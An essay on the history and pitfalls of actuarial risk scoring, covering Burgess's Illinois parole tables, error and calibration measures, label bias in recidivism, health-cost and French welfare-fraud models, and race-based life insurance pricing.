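# What the history of actuarial scoring teaches about AI systems that categorise people

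## Actuarial scoring and where it came from

An actuarial score is a number given to a person based on what happened to other people with similar characteristics. Its builders take a large set of past cases, count how often an event such as a death, a broken parole or an overpaid benefit occurred in each group of people, and give each new person the rate of the group they most resemble. Life insurers have used this method longest. Illinois introduced it into parole hearings in 1933, and welfare agencies adopted it last, to rank claimants for fraud checks. Many of the AI systems that now sort people produce actuarial scores, but a computer picks the characteristics and weights that clerks once worked out by hand.

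In the older method, an expert such as a psychiatrist or a parole officer reads the file, talks to the prisoner and forms a view. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) takes the standard definitions from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Clinical prediction relies mainly on the subjective judgment of experienced people, while actuarial prediction relies on "the mechanical combining of information for classification purposes". "Mechanical" means that the same entries always produce the same score, whoever adds them up. The entries can still be somebody's opinion, as many were in the first parole score to go into use.

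### Burgess's parole table

The idea of scoring prisoners grew out of a dispute over Massachusetts data, recounted in *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931). In 1923 Sam Warner compared 300 men who had succeeded on parole with 300 who had violated it, using some sixty items in their files, and concluded that hardly any of the items would help a parole board. Hornell Hart disagreed within months. For instance, 4 per cent of the violators had reported a mother who had been arrested or jailed, while none of the successful men had. Hart showed that this gap, though far too small to decide anyone's parole, was too large to be chance, and he proposed adding up many such gaps into one score. His explicit model was "the same scientific procedure employed by insurance companies", as quoted in *Predictive Validity and Bias in Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Champion, 2022).

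Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, was the first to apply actuarial scoring to parole. According to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026), he came to it more or less by accident. In 1926, escaping prisoners murdered an Illinois deputy warden, and police who searched the office found letters showing that officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission, which Burgess joined, and its 1928 report included his study.

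Burgess took the official files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted them on 21 factors. Vold illustrates the scoring with one factor, work record, at Joliet prison. The average violation rate there was 28.4 per cent. The rate was 44.4 per cent among men with no work record, 30.3 with casual work, 24.3 with irregular work and 12.2 with regular work. Men in a class with a rate below the average got one point and men in a class above it got none, so irregular work earned the same point as regular work despite having twice the violation rate. Burgess did this for all 21 factors and added up the points, so a high total meant a good risk. Then he counted how many men at each level had violated parole. The table gives his result for the 1,000 Joliet men; the last column multiplies the two before it.

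| Points | Men | Violation rate | Violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% | 1 |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% | 3 |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% | 8 |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% | 16 |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% | 25 |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% | 30 |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% | 126 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% | 57 |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% | 19 |

Some of the factors would be unsurprising today: the offence, criminal record, age, marital status, months served and punishments in prison. Others were nationality, neighbourhood, an intelligence rating, a psychiatrist's personality type and what Burgess called "social type", whose classes included hobo, ne'er-do-well, mean citizen, drunkard, gangster, recent immigrant and farm boy. Vold pointed out that one man could be a hobo, a drunkard and a gangster at once, and doubted that anyone else could sort the same thousand files the same way. Burgess had not re-sorted even a sample to check. Vold also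 objected that official files miss undetected violations, and that giving 21 factors equal points ignores how much more some matter than others. The objection about weights turned out to be the least serious, because when Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92, according to *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955).

Stevenson and Cox trace parole scoring to eugenic criminology, the theory that crime comes mostly from people who are defective from birth. Illinois, like other states, had indeterminate sentences, under which a parole board decided how long a prisoner served. In their account, the score was meant to rank prisoners on a scale from "normals", whom the board could release, to incorrigibles, whom it should keep. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote reprinted advice to segregate "defectives"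 during their reproductive years. His private notes listed nine kinds of neighbourhood, two of which he defined by their Black residents. Clark Tibbitts, who had worked on the 1928 study, later built a score that directly counted being Black against prisoners at another Illinois prison. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, goes further and argues that prediction in criminal law has always involved racial profiling.

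The society membership is weak evidence against the table, as Stevenson and Cox concede, since most educated Americans of the 1920s held some such beliefs. Burgess's own research was mainly about social causes of crime. The contents of the table are better evidence. Of the 21 factors, only the prison punishment record could show whether a man had changed since his sentence, so Stevenson and Cox read the total as a measure of fixed criminal propensity. But early critics of the parole studies also complained that the researchers used whatever information was on hand, and convenience would explain the omission about as well as doctrine does. It seems hard to dispute that the table counted ethnic and moral labels as if they were measurements. Some official accounts have since left these labels out. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* lists marital status, criminal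 and employment history and prison misconduct as the inputs of Burgess's tool, and mentions neither nationality nor social type.

After Illinois adopted the tables, an actuary gave the parole board the violation rate for each prisoner's group when he came up for parole. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) gives the examples of inmate A, whose group had a violation rate of 1.5 per cent, and inmate C, whose group had a rate of 85 per cent. The board was free to depart from the figure. It also had a psychiatrist's report, the prisoner's criminal history, his plans for a job and a home, and a hearing with him, and Burgess warned against using the tables "too mechanically". Parole officers also got copies of the reports so that they knew whom to watch. No other state used such an instrument until the 1960s.

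### From hunches to machine learning

Illinois also produced an early comparison between the table and human judgment. In 1934 Ferris Laune, the state's first prison actuary, asked several inmates to guess how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 the outcomes of 110 of them were known. Schuessler reports that the guesses did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and that neither did much better than assuming the average for everyone.

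Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, brought the comparison between clinicians and formulas to a wide audience in psychology. It reviewed about twenty studies and found hardly any in which the clinicians predicted better. The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) likewise judged unstructured assessments of offenders not particularly accurate, and noted that they were still widely used. Formulas do not always predict better than people, though. *Punishing Risk* (Collins 2018) cites a test by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as a popular commercial tool.

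Practitioners usually divide the history of these instruments into four generations, as does the Bureau of Justice Assistance. The first is professional judgment alone. The second consists of actuarial scores built from static factors, which are facts a prisoner cannot change, such as past convictions. These scores began with Burgess and spread in the 1970s and 1980s, and they include the Salient Factor Score, which the US Parole Commission used. Third-generation instruments added questions about criminogenic needs, which are factors that bear on crime and can change. Staff could use the assessment to choose a treatment as well as to estimate risk, and could repeat it to see whether anything had improved. The fourth generation ties the assessment to a case plan that staff follow over time.

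Harcourt, who looked at parole, sentencing guidelines and criminal profiling, found that the statistical tools used fewer and fewer factors over the century, and that most came to rely mainly on the current offence and the criminal record. The scheme gives the impression that instruments only ever took in more information, but the two accounts are compatible because the instruments had different purposes. Planning treatment requires information about a person's family and drinking, but release decisions apparently lose little without it. By 1951 Lloyd Ohlin had shown that 12 factors predicted parole outcomes in Illinois as well as Burgess's 21.

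The latest step is machine-learned models, in which software searches past records for the combination of characteristics that best predicts the outcome. The gain in accuracy can be small. Champion built a short, fully published model on the records of 6,172 people in Florida and found only a trivial difference in accuracy between it and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use widely. The tools' uses have changed more than their accuracy. Collins points out that their makers designed them for prison and parole staff, who decide how to carry out a sentence, and that some expressly warned against using them to set one. By 2018, judges in more than twenty jurisdictions were consulting them at sentencing.

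### The parts of a scoring system

Schuessler compared the parole actuary to the life insurance statistician, who tabulates deaths in a population to find the risk at each age. The arithmetic is the same, but the decisions differ. An insurer who charges a thousand forty-year-olds the same premium doesn't need to know which of them will die, because the premiums only have to cover the deaths in total. A parole board has to keep or release each man, and its mistakes about individual men do not cancel out. (The characteristics that insurers used were also a problem. Wiggins (2013), in *Managing risk, managing race*, finds race in the formulas of companies such as Prudential as well as in parole assessments.) A welfare agency is more like the parole board because it uses a score to choose which claimants to investigate, as the city of Rotterdam did with a machine-learned model.

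All of these systems have the same parts. The builder starts from a population of past cases and chooses a target outcome, the event the score is supposed to predict. Each past case needs a label, the recorded value of that outcome for that person. The builder then relates the labels to the characteristics on file to produce a score. An official or a rule sets a cutoff, and people who score above it count as high risk. On Burgess's scale, where a high score is good, they would be the people below it. Some action follows and produces new data, which somebody will eventually use to build the next version.

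| Part | Illinois parole | Life insurance | Welfare fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Men already paroled | Past policyholders | Past claimants |
| Target outcome | Parole violation | Death within a given period | Fraud or overpayment |
| Labels | Violations in the official file | Recorded deaths | Findings of earlier investigations |
| Characteristics | 21 factors | Age above all | Details in the claimant's file |
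| Score | 0 to 21 points | Expected death rate | Estimated risk |
| Cutoff | None; left to the board | Limit for refusing cover | Often set by staff capacity |
| Action | Release or refusal, supervision | Premium or refusal | Investigation |
| New data | Conduct of the men released | Later deaths | Results of the new investigations |

### Measuring the errors

Burgess's 1,000 Joliet men are enough to show the standard error measures. About 285 of them violated parole, so the base rate, the share for whom the outcome occurs, is 28.5 per cent. Suppose a board had treated everyone with nine points or fewer as high risk. (Burgess proposed no such cutoff.) It would have flagged 397 men, and every man would fall into one of four cells, which together make up what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

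| | Violated parole | Kept parole |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 202 (true positives) | 195 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 83 (false negatives) | 520 (true negatives) |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those for whom the outcome does not occur. Of the 715 men who kept their parole, the board would have flagged 195, or 27 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome does not occur. The board would have flagged 397 men in all, and the same 195 make up 49 per cent of them. A defender of the table could therefore correctly report that nearly three-quarters of the men who kept their parole would not have been flagged, and a critic could correctly report that nearly half of the flagged men kept theirs.

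The gap between the false positive rate and the false discovery rate depends heavily on the base rate. If only 50 men in the thousand violated, and the score still caught 71 per cent of violators with a false positive rate of 27 per cent, 35 of the flags would be right and about 259 would be wrong, a false discovery rate of 88 per cent. Any agency that looks for something rare has this problem, even with a decent score.

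Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the board flags only men with six points or fewer, it flags 110, 34 of them wrongly, and misses 209 of the 285 violators, for a total of 243 errors. A board that ignored the table and assumed every man would succeed would make 285 errors, so the table removes about 15 per cent of them. That was typical of the time. Schuessler reports that Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan calculated the same figure for 22 published tables and found an average of 16 per cent. No cutoff helps much with the 287 men in the middle of the table, because they share a single band with a violation rate of 43.9 per cent.

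A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the predicted outcome equally often, whatever group they belong to. If 34 per cent of all the men with ten points violate parole, calibration by nationality requires a rate of about 34 per cent among both the immigrants and the native-born men with ten points.

Men released in different years are also groups, and the Illinois tables predicted too many violations for the later ones. Burgess reported in 1936 that violations at one prison were running 24.4 per cent below expectation, and he credited careful selection by the board and better supervision. Michael Hakeem later checked a newer Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. The observed rates were again consistently lower than predicted, by about 13 per cent on average. The gap appeared within each score level, so a board that simply picked better risks could not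 have caused it. Ohlin found the same among 8,013 parolees and concluded that the table was out of date. His remedy was to correct it every year using the violations of men who had just finished their first year on parole. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of Burgess's 24.4 per cent came from good parole work and how much from an outdated table.

The last measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), ignores the cutoff and the percentages and depends only on the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violator has a riskier score than a randomly chosen non-violator, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Joliet table has an AUC of about 0.79, which would be respectable today, but Burgess set the points using the same men, which makes any score look more accurate than it is. Barkev Sanders ran a fairer test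 in the 1930s. He built a table from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, and the violation rates rose regularly from one score level to the next, much as they had at Joliet. He then scored 2,838 men released in the following six months, and the pattern was so erratic that Schuessler thought it might be due to chance.

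## The outcome a score is built to predict

AUC, calibration and error rates all compare a score with its labels, so they can't show that the labels record the wrong thing. Burgess's table predicted violations that reached an official file, and Vold complained in 1931 that many never did. The parole board presumably cared about crime whether or not anyone detected it. Goal misspecification means building a system to predict or pursue something other than what its owner wants, and a system with this fault can do well on all three measures.

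### The label and the goal

Call the outcome the owner cares about Y and the recorded value Y'. For a parole board, Y is 1 if a person commits a crime after release and 0 if not, while Y' is 1 if the police arrest that person. The training data contain only Y'. For a person with characteristics X, the model learns the expected value of Y' given X, written E[Y' | X], which here is just the share of similar people whom the police arrested. The board wants E[Y | X]. If the police never arrest innocent people, the two are related like this:

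P(arrest | X) = P(crime | X) × P(arrest given a crime | X)

Suppose the last factor is the same for everyone. Then every score is too low by the same proportion, the ranking is still right, and the board can simply lower its cutoff. But if the chance of arrest varies from person to person, the score mixes up offending with policing. Here are two invented groups that offend equally often and live in differently policed areas:

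| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who commit a crime | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of arrest for those who do | 60% | 40% |
| People arrested | 180 | 120 |
| Score the model learns | 18% | 12% |

A cutoff of 15 per cent would flag everyone in group A and nobody in group B. More data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The standard error of the 18 per cent figure is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.04 with a million. The score would also pass a calibration check perfectly, because 18 per cent of group A do get arrested.

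*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding characteristics to a model can make it worse at predicting reoffending. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because a crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend again. But a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their score, because heavy policing makes another arrest more likely.

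In general, leaving out a characteristic gives a more accurate prediction of Y if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more of Y' but less of Y, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that characteristic and that accuracy is measured by squared error. When Y' differs from Y only by random noise, the usual advice to include every characteristic is correct.

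Applying the rule requires knowing how the characteristic relates to Y, which nobody has observed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the rule on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, using real rearrests but simulated crimes. Dropping the neighbourhood improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to offend less than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people were assumed to offend sufficiently more. The arrest data could not show which assumption was right.

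### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

"Recidivism" can mean a new arrest, a new conviction or a breach of parole conditions. COMPAS estimates the likelihood of a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). PATTERN, the tool used to help decide how quickly US federal prisoners can earn time off, predicts a broader outcome. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines general recidivism as any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years, counting drunk driving but no other traffic offences.

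Of 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year, 44.8 per cent were recidivists in this sense, but only 17.2 per cent had a new arrest for violence. Among women the figures were 31.4 and 5.5 per cent. A judge who hears "high risk of recidivism" and imagines an assault is therefore usually imagining the wrong event, especially if the defendant is a woman.

People can be returned to custody for missing an appointment or failing a drug test, and breaches like these depend on how closely they are supervised as well as on how they behave. A bad score can itself lead to closer supervision, as in Illinois, which gives them more chances to be caught.

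PATTERN also overpredicts general recidivism, as measured by its own label, for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people with the same score. If police arrest Black offenders more readily for minor crimes, the tool overpredicts their actual crime by even more. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced work with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction label, which might reduce the problem. That label would exclude arrests that never led to a conviction, but it would also reflect the decisions of prosecutors and courts, which may have racial disparities of their own.

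Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the distortion in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They took 10,000 people from the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, calculated four risk scores for each, and compared Black and white people of similar age, sex and arrest history. Then they used national surveys of drug users and crime victims to estimate how often each group's crimes end in arrest, added simulated undetected crimes to everyone's record, and matched people again on total crimes. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were than white people's, in percentage points of each tool's range.

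| Tool | Target outcome | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, general | Any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent | New arrest for violence | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 (Britain) | Reconviction | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI (Virginia) | Missed court date or new arrest before trial | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The first two rows offer the fairest comparison because they belong to the same instrument. The gap is about a third smaller when the target is restricted to violence. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the undetected crimes are simulated and the arrest rates are national ones applied to a single county. The gap between Hispanic and white people hardly changed, perhaps because the victim survey had no separate arrest rates for Hispanic offenders.

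The four tools also use arrest records as inputs, so the gaps reflect distortion in both the inputs and the outcome labels. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains why distorted inputs are the easier problem. A model that includes race can learn to give less weight to a Black defendant's drug arrests, but only if the labels it learns from are accurate.

Defenders of risk scores reply that builders can avoid most of this by predicting arrests for violence, because police have less discretion over a stabbing than over cannabis possession. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that Black people made up 33 per cent of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes in the United States in 2018 and 13 per cent of the population. But Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested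 for violence matched victims' descriptions of their attackers, which suggests that the disproportion comes mainly from differences in offending.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked this reply in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using data on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police had arrested 56 per cent of the white offenders and 42 per cent of the Black ones. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62 against 44 per cent) and robbery (36 against 19), and small for rape (27 against 25). Much of the gap was geographic. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults. In Nashville, where 57 per cent were Black, they made an arrest in 54 per cent. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each city.

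So the reply is right that violent arrests don't have the bias that drug arrests have. If anything, a score trained on pooled data from these states would understate Black people's risk relative to white people's. But it would still seriously distort risk across offences. Averaged over the states, police made an arrest in 73 per cent of reported murders and 29 per cent of reported rapes, so people likely to commit rape would look much safer than they are.

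### Medical cost as a stand-in for need

Hospitals and health insurers in the United States run care programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, and many programmes use a commercial risk score to choose patients. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined one such score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). It was built to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, which insurers already record for everyone.

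Obermeyer's team had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. They compared the number of active chronic conditions in Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The score predicted cost about equally well for both races, but equally sick Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, largely because they had less access to care.

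The team then trained new models on the same data, changing only the target. With total cost as the target, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the top 3 per cent were Black. With the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent were. (A more famous pair of figures from the study, 17.7 and 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the gap in health disappeared. No retrained model produced it.)

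The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. The vendor and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This experiment used stored records, so it doesn't show how many patients later got a place they would otherwise have missed.

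A builder who has to use cost as the label can still improve the model by leaving out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used all 150 characteristics, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients.

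### Prices based on willingness to pay

An insurer that wants to forecast its spending has good reason to predict cost. The care programmes went wrong because they used predicted cost to decide who was ill. Price optimisation differs because the insurer does predict what it wants to know, and the objection is to its goal.

The insurer first estimates each customer's expected claims, as insurers always have. A second model, trained on past renewals, then predicts how likely the customer is to leave if the premium goes up. Suppose two drivers each have expected claims of £400 a year, and a 10 per cent increase would drive away one in five customers like the first but only one in fifty like the second. The insurer makes more money by raising the second driver's premium, even though the two are equally risky. This departs from actuarial fairness, the principle that a premium should equal the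 expected cost of the person's risk.

Maryland's insurance regulator told insurers in 2014 to stop the practice, and several other states followed. In a 2015 white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state regulators, recommended that customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same cover. It said insurers should not base prices on how likely a customer is to shop around or complain.

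Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that six million home and motor insurance policyholders were paying high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. Since January 2022, it has banned insurers in these markets from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one. Insurers can still predict who will stay, but they can no longer use the prediction to charge loyal customers extra at renewal.

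### Overpayments in French family benefits

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, pays 13.8 million households a month through local offices called Caf. Some of the checks on these households start from a risk score, described in Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données Entrantes » 2026*. The target outcome is an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasts at least six months. Fraud requires intent, and the label contains no information about intent: someone who hides a job and someone who misread the form count the same. (Amsterdam's welfare model had a looser label still, whether an application was "investigation-worthy".)

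In 2024 the score prompted 166,000 checks, less than 1 per cent of all checks but 46 per cent of those carried out in person. Officials classified 7 per cent of the 166,000 as fraud. CNAF states clearly that the model looks for errors, but it also presents the model in its yearly fraud report, *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), so readers could easily think the model looks for fraud.

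To see whom such a target selects, it helps to look at the random checks on which CNAF built the current version. About 18 per cent of all households had a large, long overpayment, but the share varied a lot:

| Household | Share with a large, long overpayment |
|---|---|
| Started or stopped self-employment within two years | 46% |
| Receives over €250 a month in *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners | 42% |
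| Some income, but under 0.4 of the minimum wage | 26% |
| No income | 15% |
| File managed by a legal guardian | 6% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 4% |

People with small, irregular earnings come out as riskier than people with none because they have something to get wrong every quarter. The low figure for households with a guardian fits this explanation, since somebody else helps with their forms. The fixed €600 threshold also makes households with larger benefits more likely to be counted as having an error. Over six months, a household on €150 a month reaches the threshold only if two-thirds of its benefit is wrong, while a household on €1,500 a month reaches it with an error of 7 per cent. Much of what the score measures is therefore the size and complexity of a household's benefits.

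CNAF's stated aim is to pay everyone the right amount, yet the target excludes underpayments. CNAF justifies this by saying that about 90 per cent of underpayments are corrected within two years anyway, against 40 per cent of overpayments. That gives it reasonable grounds for deciding where to send inspectors, but is less reassuring for households still waiting for money they are owed. A quarter of the money corrected by all checks in 2024 was owed to claimants.

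Until a reform in March 2025, claimants entered their own earnings each quarter. Now the form arrives already filled in with figures from employers and other agencies, and claimants accept 96 per cent of the forms unchanged. A low income on the form is no longer a strong sign of a mistake, but a claimant's correction might be, so CNAF added an input for corrections. If a household has lowered the pre-filled figure by more than €150 a month on average, in at least two declarations that no specialist unit has verified, its odds of a large overpayment are 2.9 times as high. For a household at average risk, this raises the probability from 18 per cent to about 39 per cent.

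One weakness of the 2.9 is that the training data end in March 2023, when nobody had a pre-filled form to correct. CNAF appears to have estimated the effect from gaps between what people once declared by hand and what their employers reported. Such gaps can arise when someone forgets a payslip, which is different from telling the agency that its figure is wrong. The minutes of the agency's ethics committee, CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), describe the corrections as rare and mostly mistaken, but also record that the pre-filled data sometimes contain errors, usually because information arrives late. A claimant who rightly corrects two such errors also gets the higher score, unless the specialist unit has checked them.

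Campaigners have challenged the version in use since January 2026 in court, but it has better data and fewer sensitive inputs than that might suggest. CNAF trained it on 12,000 randomly chosen files, which avoids selective labels, those that exist only for people the agency already had a reason to check. It left out nationality, sex, address, earlier checks, and behaviour such as phone calls and log-ins. CNAF published the weights and the source code. Until March 2027, the score blends two models, one for the months before pre-filled forms were introduced and one for the months after.

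But CNAF kept the 2018 target, and because benefits have risen with inflation, more households now reach the €600 threshold. Committee members compared the new version with the old one and saw little difference for most of the benefits and groups examined. CNAF agreed and attributed this to benefit rules that have hardly changed. Single parents still have a much higher risk of a large overpayment. When the members asked about indirect discrimination against single parents, CNAF answered that the inputs follow the rules of each benefit and do not target social groups. That is true of the inputs, but it does not answer the members' question about who is checked.

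### Testing a target before use

Obermeyer's method would have worked before the hospital used the score. It compares groups at the same score on a second, better measure of what the score's owner wants. Only some people need to have that measure, and the sample can be far too small to train a model on. A builder can also train one model for each candidate target and compare the lists of people they select, which takes little extra work once the data are in place. The choice of target hardly matters if the lists are nearly the same, but somebody should have to justify it if one list has almost twice as many Black patients as another.

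When nobody can observe Y, as with undetected crime, researchers can simulate it to find the range of assumptions under which a score remains acceptable. For instance, when Zilka and colleagues multiplied their estimated arrest rates for Black people by five, the gap on the general Public Safety Assessment score rose from 7.1 to 14.2 points.

But data on a better target can be hard to collect. Lenders avoid this problem because they already record the outcome they worry about, a missed payment. CNAF has to check 6,000 random households a year, and two years of checks gave it roughly 2,160 cases of large, long overpayment. If 1 per cent of households committed deliberate fraud, the same 12,000 checks would yield only 120 cases of it, which is very few for a model with 17 inputs. Each case would also need a formal finding of intent.

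Measuring reconviction takes time as well as money. The 2024 review of PATTERN followed people released by September 2019 for three years, and a conviction label would take even longer because the courts would first have to decide the cases. The National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready. A longer wait means the score is based on older cases, and Ohlin had already found in Illinois that parole tables go out of date quickly.

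## Which personal characteristics insurers may use

Disputes in life insurance have been about whether an insurer may charge someone more because of their race, sex or credit history when people with that characteristic do cost more on average. The outcome insurers predict has caused little trouble, because a death is easy to record and is the event that costs them money.

### Race-based life insurance

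In the 1870s, American companies began selling industrial insurance, small policies that paid for a worker's last illness and burial. Agents came to the door every week to collect a few cents. *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) reports that Prudential and Metropolitan Life, two of the largest sellers, at first offered Black and white customers the same terms. In March 1881, Prudential's secretary told agents that Black adults would now get a third less cover for the same weekly premium, because of their "excessive mortality". This raised the price they paid for the same amount of cover by half. Metropolitan Life made the same change later that year.

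Massachusetts banned race-based premiums and benefits in 1884. An insurer that turned down a Black applicant there also had to supply, on request, a doctor's certificate that race was not the reason. Seven more states had passed similar laws by 1902, though Rhode Island later repealed its own. These laws did not require insurers to seek Black customers. Metropolitan told its agents to stop soliciting them in the states with such laws, and Prudential stopped soliciting them everywhere. John Hancock, the third big seller, apparently never charged Black customers different prices, but it paid no commission on sales to them until about 1953, so its agents had no financial reason to sell to them. An expert witness later found that the company had sold some 70 million industrial policies by 1967, including about 550,000 to Black customers, and that 400,000 of those dated from 1954 or later.

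Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, supplied a theory to go with the prices. Hoffman, in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896), argued that Black Americans died young because of innate traits and would eventually die out. Much of the argument concerns consumption, now called tuberculosis. These are Hoffman's figures for Charleston, in deaths per 100,000 people a year:

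| Period | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1822–1848 | 347 | 342 |
| 1865–1894 | 213 | 576 |

Hoffman tried to rule out living conditions as the cause of excess deaths among Black Americans by looking at the Union army, where Black and white soldiers supposedly lived alike. Consumption killed 6.31 in every thousand Black soldiers a year and 2.18 in every thousand white ones. He concluded that the cause lay "not in the conditions of life, but in the race traits and tendencies". He blamed "immorality", citing as evidence that 26.5 per cent of Black births in Washington were illegitimate, against 2.6 per cent of white births.

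Hoffman's own numbers are hard to reconcile with an innate weakness. Such a weakness should have appeared in Charleston before 1848, when the Black and white rates were almost equal. In the army, Black soldiers caught consumption only slightly more often than white soldiers (7.26 against 6.06 cases per thousand). Hoffman also noted that many white patients went home, while Black patients stayed in hospital, often because they had no home to go to. The army death rates therefore depend partly on where people died.

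Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, published the main objection within a year. Miller, in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, pointed out that Hoffman had never compared Black people with white people living in the same conditions. Black residents of Washington had a death rate of 32.6 per thousand in the 1880 census. The rate in Munich, in Hoffman's native Germany, was 33.4. The Black death rate in the capital had also fallen by more than a quarter between 1876 and 1896, which is much too fast for a change in heredity. (Charleston's had hardly moved.)

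A medical journal's comment, *Race and Mortality* (1902), criticised Hoffman for using a double standard. Among adults around forty, the death rate of the Irish in America was twice that of native-born white people, and the death rate of Black people was nearly three times that of native-born white people. Hoffman attributed the immigrants' deaths mostly to dangerous work and poverty, but did not apply the same explanation to Black people, even though they faced more of both.

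These objections refute the theory without undermining the actuarial basis for the price. An insurer forecasting its claims needs only the death rate of each group, and a death caused by bad housing costs it as much as one caused by heredity. The theory mattered because it made the price look permanent and gave Hoffman an argument against the equal-rate laws, which he thought "the height of folly".

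A better objection to the price is that the companies charged for some differences in mortality but not others. Heen cites a study of Metropolitan's industrial policyholders from 1911 to 1916. Between the ages of 35 and 44, white men's death rate was 72 per cent higher than white women's, and Black men's was 20 per cent higher than white men's. The racial gap was much wider among the young. The industrial companies had no separate prices for men and women, but they treated white men as the standard risk and Black customers as "substandard".

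Metropolitan dropped its substandard plans for new industrial customers in 1948, under pressure from civil rights groups and a trade union. Black mortality was still far higher. Regulators had put the gap among industrial policyholders at 83 per cent in 1939. But everyone was living longer, so the company could equalise benefits without raising anyone's price. In 1961, the industry and its regulators drew up a single mortality table for all races. They built it from white deaths and added a margin, partly to cover the higher mortality of Black customers.

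Some insurers kept collecting race-based premiums long after they had stopped selling policies priced that way. In a 1988 survey of 2,753 life insurers, 52 said they had at some time charged race-based premiums, and 22 were still collecting them on policies sold earlier. Insurance Journal's *Racial Discrimination Allegations* (2000) reports that Prudential admitted to race-based pricing but said it had stopped in the 1950s. American General agreed in the same year to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders in five Southern states, some of whom had still been paying up to a third more than white customers. Metropolitan settled in 2002, having set aside $250 million for the litigation and related regulatory costs. John Hancock settled for $24.4 million in 2009, by which time most of the people who had overpaid had presumably died.

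### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Hoffman defends unequal rates by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that premiums should match expected cost. The competing principle is solidarity, under which people with different risks share costs. In its pure form, everyone pays the same.

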